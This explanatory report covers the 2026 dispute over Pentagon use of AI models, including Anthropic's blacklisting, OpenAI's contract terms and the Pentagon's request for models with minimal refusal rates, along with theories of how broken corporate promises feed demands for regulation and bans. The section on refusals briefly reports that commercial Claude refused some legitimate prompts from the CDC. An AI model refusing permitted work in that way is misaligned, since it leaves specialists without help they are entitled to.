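# Public backlash against AI companies over military work, and the calls for bans that follow

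## Military AI, company promises and the kinds of AI people want banned

Public backlash against AI companies over military work is the hostile reaction when a company appears to give up a safety commitment for a defence customer. A safety commitment is a public or contractual promise to limit how a company builds its AI or how customers use it. Backlash includes any observable response, from changed opinions and cancelled subscriptions to protests, resignations and demands for new laws. The dispute that made the subject prominent began in February 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans. The government blacklisted Anthropic, and within hours its competitor OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed its own agreement with the department. Some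 objectors wanted laws against whole kinds of AI, not just a better contract.

Since September 2025 the government has also called the department the Department of War. "The Pentagon", after its headquarters, covers both names.

### What the US military does with AI models

Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are general-purpose models, so the same software that drafts a cover letter can summarise an intelligence report or rank a list of airfields. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the four companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. It did not specify the missions, but it had earlier named intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection as areas where it wanted AI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

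Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further six months later. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he called for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of finding, tracking and striking a target. Hegseth also wanted to give all three million military and civilian staff access to leading models through a portal called GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini there on 31 August.

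Most of the controversy concerns targeting. The data company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which uses Claude and searches satellite images, drone and sensor feeds and social media for people and objects of interest. According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Maven's algorithms pick out possible targets, and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives a longer list of reported uses in Iran: recommending hundreds of targets, providing their locations, ranking them by importance and assessing whether a strike would be legal.

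US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later put the count at 13,000 in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that Maven's users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Not all of them choose targets, since the system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

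Before the strikes on Iran, US forces had reportedly used Claude in the January attack on Venezuela, in which they captured Nicolás Maduro. A senior Pentagon official said that the military had also used Grok in strikes on Iran, according to a Turkish report in Cumhuriyet, *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

Much of this comes from anonymous sources or from officials with a system to promote (Stanley spoke of "magic on the battlefield"). Outsiders can seldom tell what a model contributed to a given strike, and sometimes its maker can't either. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, while press accounts pointed to outdated intelligence,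 ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role Claude had played.

### How much a human decides

Maven is a decision-support system, which gives people information and recommendations but leaves the decision to strike to them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon defines several degrees of human involvement between a rifle and a fully autonomous drone in Directive 3000.09, a policy from 2012. The Pentagon made its first major update to the policy in January 2023 (Scharre, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the official levels to the terms academics use.

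A semi-autonomous weapon attacks a target, or a specific group of targets, that a person has chosen. Academics call this having a human in the loop. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, although the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal.

An operator-supervised weapon can select and strike targets by itself while a person watches and can step in, an arrangement known as having a "human on the loop". The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone in these terms.

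A fully autonomous weapon needs no human involvement after it is activated. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed one, the V2U drone, in February 2025. Israel's Harpy, which hunts for enemy radar, arguably met the definition in the early 1990s.

These categories depend on military policy as well as engineering. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each Altius attack, which makes the drone a semi-autonomous weapon in practice, though it is capable of more autonomy. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the common definition of autonomous weapons covers mundane systems that armies have had for decades. A ban that used this definition without exceptions would therefore reach well beyond new AI.

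The directive contains no such ban. It requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. The Brennan Center interprets it to mean that broad human decisions about where and how to use the weapon may be enough. Just Security found no reports that the United States deploys offensive weapons of this kind, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon.

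American policy is moving towards more autonomy. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that President Trump had directed the military and security agencies to speed up their use of AI. A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review the directive. In September Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). The project had near-term deadlines by early December, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

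Having a human in the loop can be a weak safeguard. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target, and that this will lead to mistakes. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not affect Maven, because a person still approves the strike, even if the review is quick.

### Usage policies and "all lawful uses"

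A usage policy lists what a company's customers agree not to do with its AI. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its commercial customers. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude, which fits with Amodei's uncertainty about Minab.

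Domestic mass surveillance means collecting or analyzing data on a country's own residents on a large scale and without individual suspicion, whether or not wiretaps are involved. The US military buys bulk commercial data, including data on Americans, without going to a judge. The Brennan Center warns that AI can combine location records and social media posts to reconstruct people's movements and associations. Anthropic told the Pentagon that legislators did not have such capabilities in mind when they wrote existing law.

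Klare (2026) recounted in *AI Goes to War* that Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of using AI for domestic surveillance and that humans would always oversee unmanned weapons. But they rejected a private company's right to set the rules. Their alternative is the "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law allows. In his January strategy, Hegseth demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

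There is a decent democratic argument for the clause, since voters can remove a government but not a software vendor. But the law sets few limits in the two areas Anthropic cared about. Congress has done very little to regulate military AI, the directive permits autonomous weapons after review, and the government can buy bulk data without a warrant. Once a company accepts "all lawful uses" with no further restrictions, anyone who wants the old limits back has to persuade Congress to enact them.

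Anthropic did not accept, and the government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier from defence work. The courts have split over the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and the California order, and the litigation continues.

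### What people want banned

A ban on a class of AI legally prohibits a whole kind of system or use, whoever makes it, so rules for only one company or contract do not count. People have called for bans on four classes.

The longest-running campaign is against autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, human rights groups and many governments want a binding international ban on developing and deploying them, which the United States, Israel and Russia oppose. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* proposes that states prohibit only those that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and limit where, for how long and against what types of target the rest can be used. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose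 members decide by consensus.

People also worry about government agencies other than the Pentagon using AI for mass surveillance. Klare describes ImmigrationOS, a Palantir system that lets the US immigration enforcement agency build dossiers from passport, Social Security and tax records. Klare found no sign that the Pentagon had joined the effort.

AI in nuclear defence covers more than launch decisions. The Pentagon is adding AI to the network that warns the president of an attack and carries the order to respond. Klare fears that software that proposes responses will misread an attack or favour escalation, and wants humans to keep overseeing every step. Missile defence is a separate use, and Amodei reportedly told the Pentagon that Anthropic would not oppose using Claude to shoot down incoming missiles.

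Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual work. People who want it banned mostly fear that nobody could control it, whether the military or a civilian company owned it. Military contracts are at most one of their reasons.

The proposals also differ in what they would forbid. Some would ban a use of AI, such as letting software make a launch decision, while keeping the model itself legal. This approach suits general-purpose models, because the same model can rank targets and write supply reports. Anthropic's two limits resembled such bans, but they covered only one customer's use of one company's models and lasted only as long as the contract.

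A ban on buying stops an agency from spending money on something. Congress could put one in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy. Similarly, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill that the Brennan Center supports, would stop agencies from buying certain sensitive information about Americans without legal process. Such a ban restricts only the buyer. An Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. No rule about Pentagon purchases would have prevented that.

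A ban on development forbids anyone from building the system at all. For people who think superintelligence would be dangerous just by existing, a weaker ban is not enough. A development ban is the hardest kind to enforce, because a government would have to inspect private laboratories at home and either trust other states to comply or verify that they do.

A U.S. Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

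### Events from 2018 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Thousands of Google employees petition against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google gives up the contract | Klare |
| 25 January 2023 | The Pentagon updates Directive 3000.09 | Scharre |
| 2024 | US intelligence and defence agencies begin using Claude | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
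| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon announces contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Albon |
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| January 2026 | US forces capture Maduro in Venezuela, reportedly with help from Claude | Brennan Center |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into AI contracts | Department of War |
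| 26 February 2026 | Amodei publicly refuses to drop Anthropic's two limits | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces the supply-chain risk designation | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI signs its own Pentagon agreement; activists protest against it in Washington on 6 March | Klare |
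| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran; a strike hits the school in Minab | O'Connor |
| 4 March 2026 | The Pentagon formally notifies Anthropic of the designation | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| 9 March 2026 | Anthropic sues in two courts | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| 8 April 2026 | A federal appeals court declines to suspend the designation | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
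| June 2026 | Trump directs the military to speed up its use of AI (reported 8 June) | Weaver |
| By July 2026 | A Senate panel approves rules on AI and autonomous weapons | Arms Control Association |
| 27 August 2026 | The California district court rules for Anthropic on most claims | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 31 August 2026 | Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini on GenAI.mil | Vincent |
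| 25 September 2026 | The appeals court upholds the designation under a separate statute | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| 30 September 2026 | Hegseth announces the plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command | Peniston |
| 13 October 2026 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| 3 November 2026 | Republicans suffer defeats in the US midterm elections | O'Connor |
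| November 2026 | Scheduled date of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference | ICRC |
| 2 December 2026 | Press reports a Pentagon memo with deadlines for the new command | Vincent |

A Senate panel acted within about five months of the blacklisting, but that timing proves little about cause. A war, the deaths at Minab and an election campaign fell in the same year, and any of them could have moved legislators. Over the same months, the Pentagon added models and doubled the number of people using Maven. The question is whether anger at a company leads to law, and under what conditions.

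## Theories of how a broken promise leads to demands for regulation

Researchers developed most of these theories by studying polluters rather than military suppliers. They wanted to know why people who learn that a company has broken a promise only sometimes demand a law. Economists have treated the company's promise as a substitute for the law. Marketing researchers have studied how people judge hypocrites, and political scientists have studied how long the public pays attention.

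### Promises that keep regulation away

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that restrain themselves so that citizens won't organise against them. Citizens who want a law have to find allies, raise money and lobby legislators, so they will campaign only if the law would benefit them enough to justify the money and effort. The company acts first by volunteering part of what the law would have required. Citizens then have less to gain from a law, and if the company volunteers enough, they won't campaign. The model resembles earlier ones in which a firm keeps a rival out of its market by making entry unprofitable, except that here the company deters its political opponents by making them better off.

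Some invented numbers illustrate the logic. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to citizens and organising a campaign would cost them 5.

| What the company's pledge is worth to citizens | What a law would add | Cost of organising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 5 | Nobody campaigns |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | Nobody campaigns |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | Citizens campaign |
| 0 (no pledge) | 10 | 5 | Citizens campaign |

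Citizens don't campaign against a company whose pledge is worth more than 5, so a company that pledges 7 promises more than it needs to. The model therefore predicts modest pledges, just large enough to prevent a campaign. It also predicts that a company can cut its pledge from 7 to 6 without facing a campaign, because the pledge stays above the threshold, but that cutting it to 2 will provoke one.

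Real campaigns often fail, which lowers the expected gain from campaigning. If a pledge is worth 2 and a law would add 8, citizens who think they have a 50% chance of winning expect to gain 4, which is less than the cost of organising. They stay at home even though the company has broken its word. Citizens also have to guess what a pledge is worth, because they can't inspect the company. If they think there is only a 50% chance that the company will honour a pledge worth 7, they will count it as 3.5. A law they were sure of winning would then add 6.5, and they would campaign. A scandal can thus create demand for regulation just by changing people's estimates, even if nobody is angry.

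Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. This supports the first half of the theory, that the threat of regulation leads companies to restrain themselves, but it doesn't show whether people start campaigning when the restraint ends.

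In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how promises affect the people who might demand a law. In experiments on voters, activists and government officials, they found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter rules. Writing for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra suggested that stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices plunge, may similarly head off a tax.

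The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, which probably matters more for military AI than for pollution. A river gets a lot cleaner if four factories out of five install filters, but if four AI companies out of five refuse to help with domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon can buy from the fifth. One company's limits therefore do little to protect citizens unless its competitors have similar ones. Under the model, losing such limits shouldn't create much new demand for law unless people had overestimated them.

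### Whether a hypocrite fares worse than a company that never promised

In the pre-emption model, citizens have as much to gain from a law when a company's pledge turns out to be worthless as when a company never made one. However, research on corporate hypocrisy suggests that a company that broke its promise should do worse than one that never made a promise.

One theory begins with people learning that a company has fallen short of a standard it announced. They judge its character as well as its conduct, concluding that it pretends to be something it isn't, and then distrust its other claims too. If they stop believing that the company can regulate itself, they may want the government to do it.

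Wagner, Lutz and Weitz published some of the early experiments on corporate hypocrisy in 2009. They told participants about a company's statement on its social responsibility and about conduct that contradicted it. Participants judged the company more hypocritical if they learned of the statement first than if they learned of the conduct first. The contradiction raised perceived hypocrisy in both orders, and the researchers concluded that such statements can do a company more harm than good.

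People may also care how the company broke its word. *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, by Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, distinguishes two reasons a company can seem hypocritical, deceptive practices and mere inconsistency. A company that openly drops a limit and explains why has been inconsistent. If it signs a contract that lets the customer ignore the limit and then tells the public the limit still stands, it is closer to deception. The wording of a Pentagon contract could therefore affect how people judge the company that signed it.

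There is decent evidence that hypocrisy costs companies money. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) combined two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 firms and found that consumers bought less from firms that falsely claimed to be socially responsible. But this finding doesn't show that hypocrisy leads people to demand legislation.

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested whether accusing companies of greenwashing, or making a business look more environmentally friendly than it is, affects public demand for regulation. In late 2019, Kolcava surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults, representative of the voting population, about either plastic packaging in shops or emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about a parliamentary procedure. A second read about the voluntary measures that retailers or car importers had promised.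 A third read the same promises followed by a magazine-style article that accused the companies of greenwashing. Everyone then rated their agreement with a series of statements on a seven-point scale.

People judged companies accused of breaking a promise more harshly than companies they had read nothing about. Those who read the accusation rated the companies' voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective (about 41% of a standard deviation) than those who read the neutral text. They also agreed more strongly, by 0.48 points, that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest.

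Kolcava found that people who read both the companies' promises and the accusation thought less of the companies but wanted roughly the same laws. Their support did not differ significantly from the neutral group's, either for making companies report what they were doing or for using legislation to cut disposable products and petrol or diesel cars. They were 0.16 points more supportive of mandatory reporting than people who had read only the promises, but that difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

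One reason the disappointment didn't carry over is that the promises hadn't reduced support for regulation overall, in contrast to what Malhotra and colleagues found, so the accusation had no lost support to restore. The promises did reduce support among left-leaning respondents and those with strong environmental views. In these groups the accusation pushed support back up, though not above the level of the neutral group, as the pre-emption model would predict. Among right-leaning respondents, support rose somewhat even after they read the promises alone, and the accusation added to it. Kolcava suggests that they may see law as a minimum standard that follows voluntary efforts. These comparisons between political groups are only correlations, though.

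Support for regulating plastic was also already high, averaging 5.11 out of 7 in the neutral group compared with 3.75 for cars, so it had less room to grow.

The experiment can't show whether hypocrisy itself caused the effect. The article on packaging also told readers that disposable paper was no better for the environment than plastic, which could have bothered them even if no one had made a promise. A better test would include a group who read about the same bad conduct by a company that had never made a promise. Kolcava also measured opinions minutes after people had read a single article, whereas campaigners have months to turn a scandal into a petition or a bill. He concluded that this kind of organised pressure was more likely to work than a broad shift in public opinion.

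### How long the public pays attention

A scandal could produce a law without changing anybody's mind about regulation. If most voters already favour a law and legislators have had no reason to hurry, the scandal may only need to push the issue to the top of the agenda.

The economist Anthony Downs doubted that public attention to an issue lasts long. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. First, experts worry about a problem, but the public takes little notice. Second, a dramatic event alarms people, and they become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Third, they learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Fourth, interest declines as people get discouraged or bored and another issue takes its place. Fifth, the problem enters a long limbo, with occasional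 revivals of interest.

Downs thought the enthusiasm could have lasting effects, because the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the second and third stages often survive into the fifth and keep working on the problem after the public has moved on. Timing is therefore very important. A bill loses much of its support if it is still in committee when people lose interest, but if it passes while they are alarmed, the law can last for decades.

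Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough to hold the public's interest for long. Military AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, since most Americans will never be near an AI-assisted strike and many believe a stronger military protects them. But Downs expected concern about the environment to fade more slowly than concern about most issues, partly because people could blame much of the pollution on a small group of rich and powerful villains. People could see a famous AI company that has gone back on its word as a similar villain.

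A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that makes the public and policymakers notice a problem at about the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), the political scientist Thomas Birkland found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and that they could also prompt interest groups to mobilise. Some groups then try to expand the issue by arguing that the accident reveals a wider failure, while others try to contain it by treating it as a one-off. The outcome depends partly on which groups are already organised.

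*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes the result as a "window of opportunity" for policy change. The political scientist John Kingdon, who developed the idea, argued that a window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. Birkland gives the example of the Exxon Valdez oil spill, where outrage over very visible damage broke a fourteen-year legislative deadlock. Legislators had already been debating oil spills for years, so they did not have to start from nothing. The theory predicts that public anger will lead to new laws fastest where someone has already drafted the legislation.

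It's doubtful that a broken promise counts as a focusing event. When a company signs a contract, nobody has yet been hurt, and the terms may be secret. A deadly strike that people can link to AI fits Birkland's idea much better, but it doesn't have to involve a broken promise. When both happen in the same week, as in 2026, it is very hard to tell which of them prompted a legislator to act.

Downs's theory is also hard to disprove. He allowed the length of each stage to vary by issue, so a law that takes three years to pass could mean either that public attention lasted that long or that it didn't matter much. The theory treats issues as if they rose and fell separately, but one can revive interest in another. A debate about AI and jobs might keep people interested in military AI, or distract them from it.

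Even a law that passes in time may do little. In discussing symbolic politics, Cahn describes the political scientist Murray Edelman's cynical view that effective elites arouse anxiety to quell it. A legislature could respond to a scandal with a hearing, a study or a vague statement of principle, and public concern might subside without anyone having to change their behavior.

### Where the anger may go instead

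The pollution models assume that the government regulates companies and that citizens can ask it to be stricter. In military AI the government is also the customer, and in 2026 the Pentagon demanded fewer limits. People may reasonably blame the Pentagon more than the company that gave in. They could still want a law, but probably a different one, such as a limit on what the military may buy or do rather than on what companies may sell. They would also be less likely to get it while the president opposed it. In the worked example, halving the odds of success was enough to stop the campaign.

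In the packaging case in Kolcava's survey, people who read the accusation agreed 0.42 points more strongly that consumers were responsible for reducing plastic waste. Kolcava suggests that they felt they should make up for the retailers' failure by shopping differently, and that this may have reduced their desire for legislation. He found no such effect for cars.

Someone who is disgusted with one chatbot can cancel a subscription and sign up with a competitor in a few minutes, and may feel that the matter ends there. If so, a large boycott could benefit the competitor without creating pressure for regulation.

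But boycotts can also be part of a campaign for regulation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a contest between a company and activists. Without a public regulator, the activists keep up a costly boycott to push the company into restraining itself. If there is a regulator, the company restrains itself to avoid regulation, and the activists boycott to make regulation more likely. A count of cancelled subscriptions doesn't show which of these aims a boycott has. It would help more to know whether the people who cancelled also signed petitions or wrote to their representatives, and what they asked for.

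Companies may conclude from a backlash that they should promise less. A company that never forbids military uses can't be caught abandoning the rule, and the 2009 experiments suggest that it is safer to make a statement after bad news than before it. But silence also has a drawback, because according to the pre-emption model, citizens have the most to gain from a law when a company has made no pledge.

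A vague pledge might suit a company better than silence or a firm commitment. If the company promises "responsible" military use, citizens might value that pledge at 6, which is enough in the worked example that nobody protests, when it is really worth 2. Critics would also struggle to show that the company had broken it.

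## What contracts and court records show the companies gave up

By March 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped very different safety commitments. Google deleted a public promise not to build weapons. OpenAI lifted a general ban on military use and later accepted the "all lawful uses" clause with some conditions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon, and the government blacklisted it over the two it kept. The companies' published rules, contracts and court filings help show which accusations of broken promises are fair.

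### Google's deleted list

In June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google never promised to give up all military work, and it said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces on things like cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

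On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they don't rule out any product. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a post about the change that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security, among other things. Five months later the Pentagon gave Google one of its four AI contracts.

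Google openly abandoned a commitment, but it's less clear what the old list would have prevented. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and its principal purpose isn't to injure anyone, even if an officer uses it to rank targets. Google could probably have signed the 2025 contract with the list still in place, though it would have had to explain how the two were consistent.

### OpenAI's rules from 2024 to March 2026

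OpenAI removed the outright ban on military use from its usage policy in January 2024, and told The Washington Times (2024) that it had made its changes to provide clarity and prevent danger. A military logistics officer could now plan deliveries with ChatGPT, but OpenAI's general terms still prohibited users from developing or using weapons.

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted much more. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was asking to use ChatGPT on the GenAI.mil portal for "all lawful uses". OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment, which it announced on 9 February. So OpenAI was already dealing with the "all lawful uses" clause more than two weeks before Anthropic publicly refused it.

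OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February and published extracts the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. On 2 March, amid criticism from users and staff, OpenAI announced more language on surveillance.

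| Subject | Published text of the February agreement | March amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | No change |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The system may not take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | No change |
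| Monitoring Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with existing surveillance law | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law |
| Data bought from companies | No mention | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with purchased personal data |
| Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Intelligence work must follow existing law | OpenAI reports that the Pentagon agreed these agencies would need a new contract, but quotes no clause |
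| Domestic law enforcement | Only where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other law permit it | No change |

The weapons clause is much weaker than the red line above it. It forbids the model to direct an autonomous weapon only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after a review. If the Pentagon approved one to fight without an operator, the clause might not stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

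OpenAI answers that the model runs only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy on the device itself. That argument is reasonable when applied to a drone that has to keep flying after it loses its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon with a working connection.

The company also assured readers that a later change in the law wouldn't loosen the contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The extracts support this only in part. They give a date for the directive but not for the surveillance laws, and the weapons clause refers only to what "law, regulation, or Department policy requires". A government lawyer could argue that this means whatever policy is in force at the time. That policy could change, since the White House ordered a review of the directive in June.

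The March amendment improved the surveillance terms. The February text never mentioned mass surveillance, and its limit on "unconstrained monitoring" would arguably have allowed a great deal of monitoring under some constraints. It protected "private information", which might not include location records that anyone can buy from a data broker. The amendment explicitly covers purchased data, so OpenAI seems to have obtained a limit on something the law would otherwise allow.

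The words "intentionally" and "deliberately" leave a loophole. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that this was a "get out of jail free card". If an analyst searched a large dataset for a foreign agent and the model returned profiles of several thousand Americans, the analyst could say that nobody set out to monitor them. Amodei had warned the Pentagon about this problem, saying that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

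Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded the NSA. He found it implausible that OpenAI's tools would be kept out of urgent intelligence work during the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political fundraising group partly funded by Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral observer. Still, OpenAI could have answered him by publishing the clause.

People who accused OpenAI of signing away its limits were therefore mostly right about weapons and less so about surveillance, at least after 2 March. OpenAI's stated red line is firmer than the contract clause behind it, which looks a bit like deception, but deception seems unlikely because OpenAI published both on the same page.

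### The request for a model that rarely refuses

Even when the usage policy allows a request, the model can refuse it because its developer has trained it to. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described records the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and published on 8 September. One of them, labelled P00003, expanded OpenAI's 2025 contract. The required deliverables included "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates".

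OpenAI said it had never agreed to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The Pentagon's account kept changing. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it wasn't the final version. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date.

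A separate page that both sides signed on 6 February shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, but it doesn't show which one. The records are therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but poor evidence of what OpenAI accepted. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which doesn't rule out a contract that has since been replaced. OpenAI's denial is broader and could well be true, since companies often strike out each other's clauses. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, though the documents came from the government.)

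It's also unclear how alarming the phrase is. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thought it probably meant little or no safeguards. It could also mean that the model would answer legitimate requests from specialists, since people who study diseases or defuse bombs need answers that a company wouldn't give to just anyone. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. How alarming the phrase is depends on which requests the Pentagon wanted the model to stop refusing, and the document doesn't list them.

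OpenAI's agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading on mission models, but everything under it is blacked out. The next day OpenAI said it wasn't supplying models with their "guardrails off", but outsiders can't check that statement against the contract. Even the full text wouldn't show what officers ask the model to do or how often it refuses. Any records of this are on classified networks.

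### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

Anthropic compromised more than its public image suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that when the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for Claude without usage restrictions, the company agreed to drop most of them. It kept two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses about these two from 4 December to 4 March.

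Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. It considered Claude not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how bad a mistake would be. That doesn't commit the company to staying out of autonomous weapons permanently, because a better model would remove the objection. The surveillance limit was based more on principle. Anthropic argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, and a better model would presumably widen that gap.

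Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but the tool can't block anything. Anthropic has no access to the scores, so it might never have found out if an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance.

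OpenAI claimed to have solved this problem by running its own safety software in the cloud, including classifiers that check whether anyone is crossing its red lines, and by having staff with security clearances work alongside the government. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. But if OpenAI's description is accurate, it has a better means of enforcement than Anthropic ever did, although Anthropic's wording was firmer.

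Anthropic did drop a well-known promise in the same weeks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3, released in late February 2026, withdrew the commitment to pause unilaterally and relied more on published safety goals and risk reports. This was a substantial retreat. But the policy deals with catastrophic risks from the models themselves, so the revision didn't change either of the limits in dispute with the Pentagon, although someone who read about both in one week could easily have thought it did.

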